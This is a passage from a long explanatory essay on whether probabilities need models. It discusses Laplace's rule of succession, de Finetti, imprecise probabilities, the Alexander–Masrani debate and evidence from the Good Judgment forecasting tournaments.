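A forecaster can also get a number from records of past cases, using a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found in the eighteenth century. Suppose an outcome has occurred s times in n cases. We assume that it has the same unknown chance θ in every case, that the cases are independent once we know θ, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. *Rule of succession* states these assumptions in technical terms, as a binomial likelihood and a uniform prior.

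Now picture a line one metre long. Drop a marker on it at random, and let its distance from the left end be θ. Then drop a ball at random for each case, and count the case as a success if the ball lands to the left of the marker. Each ball has a chance of θ of doing so, just as we assumed. After n cases there are n balls and one marker on the line, which divide it into n + 2 gaps. If s balls lie to the left of the marker, then s + 1 of the gaps do too. Since all of the positions were random, the next ball is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, so

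P(success in the next case) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Calculus gives the same result. The numerator below is the prior probability of seeing the record followed by another success, and the denominator is the prior probability of the record alone:

∫ θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession, which gives the 8/12 chance of another head after seven heads in ten tosses. With no cases, it gives 1/2, Alexander's answer for someone with zero knowledge of a yes-or-no question.

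The rule is most useful for things that have never happened. Between August 1945 and August 2025, nobody used a nuclear weapon in war. If we count this as zero events in 80 years, the rule gives a chance of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the following year. Counting months instead of years barely changes the result. The chance of at least one use in the following ten years is about 11%.

The choice of prior makes more difference, as it did with the theorems that nobody has disproved. Treating every value of θ as equally plausible means assuming, before seeing the record, that the yearly chance of nuclear war was as likely to be above 50% as below it. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), so it gives more weight to chances near zero and one. With this prior the formula becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), and 80 years without nuclear war give a yearly chance of 0.5/81,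 or about 0.6%. The ten-year chance falls to about 6%.

The estimate also depends on how we divide the possibilities. One way to extend Laplace's rule to more than two outcomes is to add one imaginary case for each, but *Rule of succession* warns that this has unexpected consequences. Suppose we divide nuclear use into use by a superpower, by a smaller state and by a terrorist group. With "no use", that makes four outcomes, and the chance of some kind of use next year becomes 3/84, or about 3.6%. This is about three times the estimate with two outcomes, although we have learned nothing new about nuclear weapons.

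The rule also treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, like any other year. *What is probability?* argues more generally that long-run frequencies aren't stationary in practice and that statistical inference depends on assumptions that will be false, though Gelman still considers probability useful. For nuclear war, 1% is a sensible starting point, but someone who knows about treaties, arsenals and near misses has reasons to adjust it, and the rule doesn't specify by how much.

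### When the order of cases doesn't matter

Laplace's rule starts with an unknown chance θ that is the same in every case. De Finetti, who denied that such chances exist outside people's minds, found a way to avoid this assumption. Suppose a doctor is about to give a series of patients a new drug and thinks the order of the results is irrelevant. For her, "cured, cured, not cured" is as likely as "not cured, cured, cured", and the same holds for longer series. She can state these beliefs, which statisticians call exchangeable, without mentioning a chance, a parameter or a random process.

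De Finetti proved that her beliefs must nevertheless have a particular form. If she would think the same about a series of any length, there is exactly one distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 for which

P(a particular series of n results with s cures) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n − s) dF(θ)

The integrand is the probability of the series if every patient had the same chance θ of a cure, independently of the others. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by F. So the doctor is committed to a statistical model even if she has never heard of one, because her beliefs are a mixture of the simple coin-tossing models that statisticians use, with F as her prior.

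For the suspect coin, F puts half its weight on 80% heads and half on 20%. The probability of two heads followed by a tail is ½ × (0.8² × 0.2) + ½ × (0.2² × 0.8) = 8%, and it is still 8% if the tail comes first or second. The probability of three heads in a row is 26%, compared with 12.5% for a fair coin, because each head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

De Finetti's formula requires the condition about series of any length. If you draw both balls from a bag that holds one white ball and one black one, either order is equally likely, so your beliefs are exchangeable. But you can't draw two balls of the same color, and no mixture of coins gives that result, since any coin can land the same way twice. The formula doesn't apply because the series can't continue past two draws.

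The theorem offers an answer to Stark's objection that treating a past rate as a probability requires assuming a random process. De Finetti needs only a judgment that certain cases are alike. If the doctor thinks that the order doesn't matter and hasn't ruled out any value of θ, a long record will bring her forecast close to the observed rate, without her having to claim that the patients' responses are random. Stark could reply that the doctor also has to justify her judgment that the patients are alike, since the order does matter if later patients are sicker or she gets better at giving the drug.

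The theorem also doesn't determine F. Two doctors can agree that the order of the patients is irrelevant, yet one may give the first patient a 20% chance of a cure and the other 70%. The theorem doesn't help with a question like the Mars landing either, because nobody considers it one of a series of interchangeable cases. Weak knowledge amounts to a statistical model when it includes a judgment that cases are interchangeable, and many forecasters can't honestly make that judgment.

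### Orderings and ranges

Often a person knows only that one outcome is more likely than another. Suppose a political analyst thinks a bill is more likely to fail than to pass with amendments, and more likely to pass with amendments than to pass unchanged. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the probability of failure must be at least a third, that of passing with amendments at most a half, and that of passing unchanged at most a third. Many forecasts fit her ordering, including 40%, 35% and 25%, and 90%, 9% and 1%.

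According to the encyclopedia entry *De Finetti, Bruno*, de Finetti worked out how to turn comparisons of likelihood into numbers. If a person's comparisons satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents them. The analyst could compare the bill's failure with drawing a white ball from an urn. If she thinks failure is more likely than drawing a white ball from an urn with 59% white balls, but less likely than drawing one from an urn with 61%, her probability is about 60%. This assumes she can always answer. If she can't compare failure with any urn between 45% and 75%, the method gives her that range instead of a single number.

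Jaynes used a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox to argue that reasonable degrees of belief must follow the laws of probability. A commenter in *Pay no attention to the Model Behind the Curtain!* took the theorem to imply that all uncertainty is essentially probability. Another commenter replied that Cox assumes a real number can represent the plausibility of every claim. The reply is right, and Jaynes states this assumption openly. Someone can therefore accept Cox's proof and still doubt that her knowledge fixes a number for every claim.

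The usual way to represent such a person's beliefs is with an imprecise probability, which is the set of all probability distributions consistent with what she knows. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, the chance of red is exactly one third. The chance of black is anywhere from zero to two thirds, but the chance of "black or yellow" is exactly two thirds. People who prefer the bet whose lower probability is greater will choose red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as many people do.

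Imprecise probabilities also measure how much someone knows, at least when she has a record to learn from. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure. If we keep the two extra cases but don't specify how many are successes, the probability of success in the next case ranges from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n cases. Before there are any data, this range runs from 0% to 100%. After 80 years without nuclear war, it runs from 0% to about 2.4%. If there had been eight such wars, it would run from about 9.8% to 12.2%. The last two ranges are equally wide because the width depends only on the length of the record, which a single probability doesn't show.

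But someone still has to decide how many extra cases to allow. Allowing five instead of two raises the upper end for nuclear war from 2.4% to 5.9%. We can't avoid the choice by admitting every possible prior, because no amount of data would shift some of them, and the range would stay at 0% to 100%. So a person who finds "1.2%" arbitrary may find "between 0% and 2.4%" just as arbitrary.

### The chance that something else happens

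A forecaster starts with a list of possible outcomes, whether she uses one distribution or a set of them. Chapman argues that, outside games, nobody can complete this list. His essay *The probability of green cheese*, on his website Meaningness, gives the example of estimating your chance of crossing a river in a rowing boat. You might put a missing oar at 1%, a hole in the boat at about the same, and a broken arm at 0.1%. Then you think of electric eels, an Ebola epidemic and an invasion from space. If you stop listing problems before you run out of ideas, you will underestimate the chance of failure. And nobody would ever think of some of the things that could stop you.

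Chapman objects to the natural solution of adding an outcome called "something else happens" and giving it a probability, because this amounts to a probabilistic model of the entire rest of the universe. A supernova could keep you from crossing the river, so the probability you give it includes the chance of a supernova even if you never thought of one. Chapman calls the limited set of possibilities that people reason about a "small world", a term from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage considered the choice of a small world "a matter of judgement and experience" and doubted that anyone could state complete principles for making it.

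A Bayesian can reply that we can estimate how often the rest of the universe interferes without describing it. If surprises stopped three of your last 200 crossings, Laplace's rule gives about a 2% chance that one will stop your next crossing. Chapman grants that someone who regularly uses a rowing boat may have good enough estimates from experience, and directs the objection mainly at unfamiliar territory, such as scientific research.

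To show how things go wrong there, Chapman imagines an astronomer who points a telescope at a small crater on the moon after a colleague reports an odd explosion. The software compares the light with a database of materials and reports "green cheese, with probability 0.9837". The astronomer doesn't believe it. Perhaps a cleaner dropped a crumb on a lens. The calculation excluded that possibility by assuming nothing was in the way of the light.

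A Bayesian would say that the astronomer has a larger model than the software. Suppose her prior probability is one in a billion that the crater contains cheese and one in 10,000 that someone tampered with the software. If a tamperer would choose green cheese one time in ten, then tampering had a one in 100,000 chance of producing this report, while real cheese had at most a one in a billion chance. She should therefore think tampering about 10,000 times as likely as cheese. Even if these rough guesses were wrong by a factor of 100, she would still be right not to believe the software.

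This works because she can say how likely the report would be if someone had tampered with the software. She can't do the same for "something else" because she doesn't know what it is, so she can't update its probability. In Chapman's story, she realises that it is April Fools' Day, which makes a prank more likely. Then she remembers hearing that the Chinese space agency had promised a "special surprise", and wonders whether it has exploded a cheese bomb on the moon, which is unlike anything on her list.

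She can add the bomb now and ask what probability she would have given it yesterday. *Good if make prior after data instead of before* defends something like this with the example of aliens. "There are aliens" covers furry aliens, slimy aliens and aliens that like synthwave music, and someone who gave a single prior to all of them may not have thought about which kinds would explain what she later saw. Separating them afterward is reasonable, but because she already knows the result, she may give too high a prior to whatever would explain it.

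The most ambitious Bayesian response is to start with a list of possibilities so long that nothing is missing. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives some probability to every universe that a computer program could generate. No computer can carry it out exactly. *Probabilities are not the right concept* raises a further problem, which it credits to Wei Dai. Suppose that advanced aliens, who have always been honest with us, say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. No program can do this, so no universe on the list contains such a device, and the method gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can't raise on any amount of evidence. Some Bayesians therefore require a positive probability for everything possible, but this doesn't settle how much probability to set aside for possibilities that nobody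 has described.

Chapman's objection applies equally to models in the strong sense. Chapman notes that a frequentist model describes the process that generates the data, and a supernova would upset its predictions too. Even the lottery is a small world, because the one in 100 million chance of winning assumes that the draw goes ahead, the organisers are honest and nobody has forged the winning ticket. A player who wants to allow for fraud has to rely on what she knows about lotteries and the people who run them, which is a model only in the weak sense.

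## The argument that without a model there is no probability

The readers who told Alexander that nobody can use probability without a well-defined model were relying on an argument with two premises:

1. A probability for an event is meaningful only if someone has a model of the event.
2. Nobody has a model of this event.
3. So nobody can give a meaningful probability for it.

The conclusion follows if "model" means the same thing in both premises. On the weak definition, the first premise is plausible. A commenter in utilistrutil's discussion thread accepts something like it, writing that a prior requires "some sort of model that you can use to expect things or not". But the second premise is almost always false on this definition, since anyone who argues about Mars missions or elections knows something about them. On the strong definition, the second premise is often true, because nobody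 can calculate the chance of a Mars landing from agreed inputs. But the first premise then needs a defence, since people give probabilities every day without calculating them.

The argument seems stronger than it is when the meaning of "model" changes partway through. Suppose a forecaster agrees with a critic that she shouldn't give a probability for something she knows nothing about, and that she has no data set or equations. The argument then equivocates, because the premise that she needs a model to give a probability is true only on the weak definition, and the premise that she has no model is true only on the strong one.

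### Whether a probability needs a calculated model

*Probabilities Are Less Real Than You Think* (2024), a blog post, defends the first premise with the example of a coin toss. The randomness in a toss could come from the unknown starting conditions, the unknown imbalance of the coin, or quantum effects. Each answer leads to a different model, so the blogger concludes that heads has a probability only relative to a model. Elections and the weather involve many more choices of this kind. This is a good reason to think that every probability depends on assumptions, as Briggs also holds, but it doesn't show that someone has to write the assumptions down or calculate anything from them.

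A 2021 blog post with the same title as Gelman's *What is probability?* reaches a similar view with a different argument. It argues that most physical systems have no well-defined probabilities. The exceptions are gambling devices, which people build to discard information and produce symmetries. To give anything else a probability, we have to compare it to an idealised gambling device, and several comparisons may be plausible. But a forecaster who says that a Mars landing is about as likely as drawing a white ball from an urn of 100 balls, five of them white, has made such a comparison, so we can question her choice of five but can't object that she has no comparison.

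Even textbook calculations rest on false models. An article in Scientific American discusses a medical trial whose analysis assumes that all the patients in a group had the same chance of surviving for 28 days. They didn't, but the treatment's effect was so large that a more realistic model would hardly change the conclusion. So a critic can reasonably demand only a model that is good enough, and deciding what is good enough takes judgment. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes the related point that when several models could apply, people have to reason informally about how much to trust each. If that judgment also needed a calculated model, choosing the second model would require a third, and so on.

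A better defence comes from a blog post on how people in effective altruism use numbers, *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*. It describes someone at a poker table who doesn't know the rules, what is in a deck, or even what a card game is. It would be more sensible for her to ask what everyone is doing than to assign probabilities to whatever she imagines might happen and make the bet with the highest expected value. The standard arguments for having probabilities concern ideal reasoners who already have a complete list of possibilities, so she can't use them to decide when to stop asking questions and start assigning numbers.

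This is a limit of the weak definition, because the newcomer knows a few things about the table and would still do badly by betting on them. But she can fix the problem by learning the rules, without calculating anything. Her ignorance makes most of her numbers useless rather than meaningless, and she could still give a sensible probability that the players will go home before dawn.

Alexander answers the first premise by arguing that a number can do everything we want from a probability even if nobody calculated it. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might tell a client that there is a 17% chance of Joe Biden being impeached. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil company that used its numbers would do better than one that picked numbers at random. If someone insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability"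 and keep using it the same way. That would reduce the first premise to a dispute about a word. But the renamed number is valuable because of the team's record, and using the same word for another forecaster's number doesn't give it that value if the forecaster has no record on similar questions.

### The president and the spacecraft

Alexander replied in 2015 that refusing to judge probabilities would make it impossible to act. In the passage that Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, NASA warns the president that a saucer-shaped craft has passed the moon's orbit and will land in the western United States within a day. The president answers that he has no model of the possible outcomes. He says that putting the military on alert might help or hurt, and that he can't say whether to send linguists because even speculating would claim knowledge he doesn't have.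 When he hears that Israel plans to shoot at the craft because it "freaks them out", he has no opinion about that either.

Alexander says a real president would do something, and would probably alert the military but not the banana plantations. In Alexander's view, this implies a probability judgment that the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

The dialogue is effective against anyone who thinks that without a calculated model we have no idea what to do. The president knows what armies and missiles do and how people react when someone shoots at them, so he has a model in the weak sense. But his choice doesn't imply the judgment that Alexander draws from it, because the stakes are different. If an alert costs $50 million and would prevent $100 billion of damage in an attack, it is worth ordering when the chance of an attack is above one in 2,000. If warning the plantations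 costs $1 million and would save $100,000 worth of embarrassment should the aliens want bananas, it is a waste of money even if the aliens are certain to want them. A president who put the chance of an attack at 1% and of a request for bananas at 10% should still alert the army and leave the plantations alone.

### From one choice to one number

Suppose a government can have $1 billion for certain, or take a gamble that pays $1 trillion if some unprecedented project succeeds and nothing if it fails. If p is the chance of success, the gamble is worth p × $1 trillion on average, which is more than $1 billion if p is above 0.1%. A risk-neutral government, meaning one that cares only about the average amount of money, acts as if p is at least 0.1% if it takes the gamble, and at most 0.1% if it takes the sure billion. We can infer only these bounds from its choice, since taking the gamble is compatible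 with a p of 0.2% or 99%.

Few people are risk-neutral about such sums. A common assumption is that the value of money grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same. A billionaire with exactly $1 billion would then take the gamble only if

p × ln(1,001) ≥ ln(2)

which requires p to be at least 10%. For someone with $10,000, the threshold is 62.5%. So a person who takes the sure billion may think that the project will probably succeed. A commenter on *On expected utility, part 1* makes the same point about lives: a rational person can prefer saving one life for certain to a small chance of saving a thousand.

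Mauricio, a student of politics, economics and philosophy who exchanged letters with Masrani in 2020, states the inference more carefully than Alexander. In *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, he writes that if a choice is the best one, we can infer credences from it once we fix a utility function, which measures how much the chooser values each outcome. We can also fix the credences and infer the values, but we can't infer either from the choice alone.

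To separate belief from value, we can offer the same prize on different events, as with the bets on Mars and the urn. Because the prize is the same on both sides, its value cancels out and only the probabilities matter. Savage proved in 1954 that a person's choices determine a single probability for every event if they satisfy certain axioms. The main ones are roughly these:

- She can compare any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
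- If two options have the same result in some circumstances, she ignores those circumstances when choosing between them.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- A prize is worth the same to her whichever event wins it.
- She can divide the possibilities into events as unlikely as she likes, for instance by adding a long series of coin tosses.

If all of this holds, she acts as if she had one probability for each event and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks such theorems are the best arguments for maximising expected utility. *On expected utility, part 1* summarises them as showing that a person's choices meet certain attractive standards of rationality if and only if she acts like someone who maximises expected utility.

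People can reject the axioms, and sometimes they should. Many people's choices in Ellsberg's urn violate the second axiom, because their preference reverses when yellow becomes a winning colour in both bets. The fourth axiom fails in the president's case. If money would be worth half as much to him after an alien attack, and he has no preference between a bet on an attack and a bet on an urn with 2% white balls, his credence in an attack is about 4%, not 2%. The method can't measure credence in human extinction at all, because nobody would be left to collect the prize.

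A second way to arrive at numbers, the Dutch book argument, uses bets that guarantee a loss. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the actor Jon Hamm will enslave us in a white egg-shaped gadget, and also 90% sure that he won't. She would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he does and 90 cents for one worth $1 if he doesn't, spending $1.80 to receive exactly $1. The argument shows that her two numbers must add up to 100%, but not what each should be.

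The Dutch book argument also assumes that the bettor will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Suppose instead that she pays at most 20 cents for the first ticket and sells it for no less than 60. She then pays at most 40 cents for the second and sells it for no less than 80. Buying both costs her at most 60 cents for a certain dollar. Selling both brings in at least $1.40, and she pays out only $1. Nobody can trap her into a sure loss, although she has no single probability. Masrani wrongly treats the Dutch book argument as a consequence of Cox's theorem, but he is right that no law of nature forces us to assume a single number for each belief.

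Carlsmith (2022) goes through these arguments and several related ones in *On expected utility, part 4*. None of them could help Alexander's president find his probability, since they only require his choices to be consistent with one another.

### Deciding by criticism

Masrani rejects the claim that making decisions implies having probabilities. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he asks how someone would choose a breakfast drink by maximising expected utility. She must first decide which drinks to consider, which consequences each might have, how likely each consequence is, and how much she values it. If she makes those decisions by maximising expected utility too, she needs another set of lists and numbers, and so on forever. She must therefore be using some other method.

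Mauricio answered in *Human Decision Making* that people start with some beliefs and preferences that they were born with or developed without choosing. Masrani accepted that this stops the regress, but pointed out that Mauricio was also conceding that some other process exists in the brain.

His description of that process comes from critical rationalism, Karl Popper's philosophy. We think of possible actions and why each might work, then criticise them and ask other people to do the same. We repeat this for as long as the decision deserves, until one option survives. On this account, the president thinks of alerting the banana plantations, sees at once that it would accomplish nothing, and doesn't raise it with his advisers. He asks them what might happen if he alerts the military. Eventually he decides to do that and to call the Israelis only if things get worse.

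Masrani thinks this method has an advantage over weighing fixed options because it produces new ones. When a friend was unsure whether to leave his job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking a leave of absence. He would keep expected value as one kind of criticism among many. It works well for a program that plays Go, where the moves and the goal are clear and the program can play endless games.

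Masrani also objects to the numbers themselves. He is not a frequentist, but he says that made-up numbers must be "constrained by data (simulated or real)" to be more than a measure of how confident the speaker feels. He thinks nobody would learn anything from his imagined exchange with Ord, because the experts offer numbers in place of arguments. He thinks a good forecasting record doesn't help, because it is only evidence about the forecaster. We could have learned the same thing about Alexander's confidence by testing him on pub quiz questions.

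Masrani adds an argument from Popper against forecasts of history. The future depends heavily on what people will discover, and we can't know today what we will discover tomorrow. Masrani extends this argument to probabilities, because we would have to spread them over events we can't yet describe. He later limited the argument to forecasts that depend on future knowledge, such as those about superintelligent AI, and excluded forecasts about comets and volcanoes.

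Mauricio agreed with much of this as advice. He thinks that expected utility already includes it, because looking for new options and listening to criticism are themselves actions with high expected value. Someone who doesn't know whether she is infectious shouldn't simply choose between isolating and going out if she can take a test first. He also gave two reasons to use credences for one-off events:

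- Even if such an event has no objective probability, it either happens or it doesn't, and good forecasters give higher numbers to things that happen. People who act on those numbers will tend to make better bets. Mauricio admitted that "tend to" brings probability back in, so the argument is circular.
- To escape the circle, he supposed that the universe is infinite or at least enormous, and that it contains vast numbers of people in almost exactly our situation, who will choose as we do. The probability of an outcome is then the share of those people for whom it happens, so there is something to count after all.

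Masrani found the second argument too remote from human decisions to pursue. In *Closing thoughts (Vaden)*, he wrote that he had little interest in which theory was the best ideal and had always been concerned with how seriously people take made-up numbers.

Masrani is right about how people deliberate, and his account undermines Alexander's claim that any decision implies a probability. But the criticisms made by the president in his example depend on what is likely. Alerting the plantations would be pointless only if the aliens probably aren't coming for bananas, or if it wouldn't matter if they were. One adviser might warn that an alert could provoke the aliens, and another might warn that the country would be defenceless without one. Both criticisms are sound and the craft lands tomorrow, so Masrani's instruction to keep going until one option is left won't help. The president has to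 judge which danger is greater, though he may not need a number to do so. A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* imagines a decision-maker who hears that a measure would cut a risk from 27.45% to 13.725% and cares only that it halves the risk.

The requirement of data is also unclear. If simulated data count, the epidemic simulation with a guessed range of inputs meets it, although the result was 20% or 60% depending on the guess. If only real data count, a forecaster's record meets it too. That record is evidence about the forecaster, but we can learn about events from a forecaster with a good record, just as we learn about the weather from a thermometer that has passed a test. A pub quiz score would be a poor substitute for the record because a quiz doesn't test whether someone can judge what hasn't happened yet. As for Popper's argument, we can't describe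 a future cure for a disease without discovering it, but we can still have reasons to think that someone will find one within twenty years.

Mauricio's argument is weakest where no record exists. In a note added to *Closing thoughts (Mauricio)* in September 2020, he conceded that credences mean little when there is hardly any data and a community is prone to groupthink, and he gave forecasts about human-level AI as an example. He proposed starting with equal weights for the possible outcomes and moving away from them only for very good reasons. But equal weights depend on how we divide the possibilities, which is why the chance of a Mars landing came out as either 50% or 75%. He had made a better suggestion in the first letter of the exchange, *Response to 'Philosophy of Probability II'*, which recommends wide intervals for guesses that would otherwise look too authoritative.

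### Choosing without a precise credence

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) develops this idea into a different answer to Alexander. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, accepts that we have to act and that some outcomes are more likely than others, but he denies that we must therefore have a single probability for everything. If someone forces you to name a number, your answer shows what you do under pressure, not what you believe. He disputes Savage's first axiom, that a rational person can compare any two options.

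Most people already accept a little imprecision in probabilities. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". Hardly anyone thinks the evidence supports all those digits. The dispute is about how imprecise probabilities can be, and DiGiovanni thinks they can be imprecise enough to affect decisions.

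DiGiovanni's main example is whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give less careful developers the lead. Even after long thought, you may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help, more likely to harm, or equally likely to do either. DiGiovanni represents this state with an imprecise probability, which is a set of probability distributions. He suggests that you rule out an option only if some other option is better according to every distribution in the set.

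The choice between a sure $1 billion and a possible $1 trillion shows how this differs from being evenly balanced. Suppose your probability for the project's success runs from 0.01% to 1%. If you are risk-neutral, the gamble is then worth anything from $100 million to $10 billion, so you may choose either option. If the sure payment rises to $1.1 billion, you may still choose either. A risk-neutral person whose probability was exactly 0.1% would have been indifferent at first, but would now prefer the sure payment. DiGiovanni makes the same point about an open letter in favour of a pause. An increase from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000 would be some evidence for a pause, but it needn't be enough to end your indecision.

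The main objection is that decisions can depend on the ends of the range, which are as arbitrary here as they were for nuclear war. If your range for the project started at 0.2% instead of 0.01%, the gamble would be worth at least $2 billion and you would have to take it. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends are vague and that no formal range describes a person's beliefs perfectly, but replies that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way. This is fair when every reasonable range leads to the same decision, as with whether to walk blindfolded into traffic. When reasonable ranges lead to different decisions, choosing among them is about as arbitrary as the forecaster's choice of a single number.

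Wide ranges also rule out few options. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that this way of deciding may not even settle whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to Make-a-Wish, because saving lives affects population growth, and therefore the distant future, in ways nobody can weigh. Some philosophers take this as proof that the ranges are too wide. DiGiovanni thinks they are reasoning backwards, from what they want to do to what they should believe. He would choose between the remaining options on other moral grounds, such as a duty to stop atrocities happening now.

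## How accurate forecasts are with and without a calculated model

A single forecast is almost impossible to grade. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, she may have judged badly or just been unlucky. Hundreds of forecasts are easier to grade. If they carried no information, forecasters would do no better than someone who always says 50%, the best forecasters one year would be average the next, and rounding the forecasts off would not make them less accurate. Researchers have tested all three predictions, mostly with questions about world politics.

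They usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong gets 1.

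In the city where it rains on three days out of ten, the person who says "30%" every morning scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is only a little better than saying 50%. Another forecaster, who says 80% on the days when it rains and 10% on the days when it doesn't, scores 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.019. She is less well calibrated than the first person, because it rains on all of her 80% days, but she scores better because her forecasts are far more useful.

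The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%. If she says 90%, she expects a worse score, 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012 or North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb by a certain date. IARPA did not try to choose questions that suited statistical models.

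*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The researchers assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

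Mellers and her colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Halving their second-year results makes them comparable with the scores for rain:

| Group | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained individuals | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

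*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that giving every outcome the same probability would have scored about 0.27 on that year's questions. Untrained people facing a new question did only slightly better. Superforecasters were as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last.

Luck can't explain much of this, because about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. But their second-year scores exaggerate their individual skill, since they also benefited from working together.

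*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used a rounding test to examine whether foreign policy analysts lose anything by using vague words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean the odds were good.

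Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. With seven bins, about as many as the intelligence agencies' official list of phrases provides, superforecasters' scores got 40% worse on average. With three bins, roughly "low", "medium" and "high", they got 236% worse. Untrained individuals' scores got only 0.5% worse with seven bins and 6% worse with three.

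The huge percentages come mostly from forecasts near 0% and 100%. If a superforecaster gives 3% to an event that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0009. Rounding her forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven bins, raises her score to about 0.005, which is more than five times as high but still tiny. The median loss for superforecasters with seven bins was 10%. For forecasts between 43% and 56%, rounding made their scores less than 2% worse.

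The test also gives a rough limit to superforecasters' precision. On average, rounding their forecasts detectably reduced accuracy until the researchers used about 11 bins, each nine percentage points wide. So there is good evidence that a superforecaster's 20% differs meaningfully from her 30%. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* claims that the last digit of a forecast like 23% also adds information, but there is less evidence for this. Kokotajlo first reported that rounding to the nearest five percentage points hurt superforecasters' accuracy, then later corrected this to say the figure may be ten. Finer digits may still add a little information, but too little to detect with 380 questions.

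The rounding test compares a person's forecasts with rounded versions of the same forecasts. If rounding makes them less accurate, the original numbers must have contained information that rounding removed. This result is hard to dismiss as evidence only about the forecaster, which is how Masrani regards a good record.

Most superforecasters reached these numbers without calculating them. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, many are good at mathematics but tend to say they don't explicitly use numbers when they forecast. Gossett (2020), in *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*, mentions a mathematics professor, Lionel Levine, who set out to forecast well without any mathematics. Another superforecaster, Tim Minto, knew Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but never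 used it in hundreds of updates.

Some superforecasters do build simulations, and the training also taught people to look for reference classes and to average the results of existing models and polls. When trained forecasters labelled which lessons they had used, only comparison with similar cases was associated with significantly better forecasts. The project also calculated its official forecasts with an algorithm that pooled the volunteers' numbers, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. Like the Global Priorities Project's calculator, this algorithm is a model in the strong sense that takes judgments as inputs, but its builders could check it against hundreds of outcomes.

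### Formulas against experts

The tournaments mostly compared people with each other. An older line of research compares people with formulas, and the people usually do worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one. For example, a formula that used only a student's school rank and aptitude test score predicted university grades about as well as counsellors who knew both figures and had interviewed the student.

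William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgment in medicine, psychology and related fields in a meta-analysis published in 2000. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were about equally accurate.

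Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock found something similar in politics. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected tens of thousands of predictions from more than 250 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Kokotajlo reports that many of them did worse than chance and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, including ones that just extended the current trend. A more formal statistical model did best.

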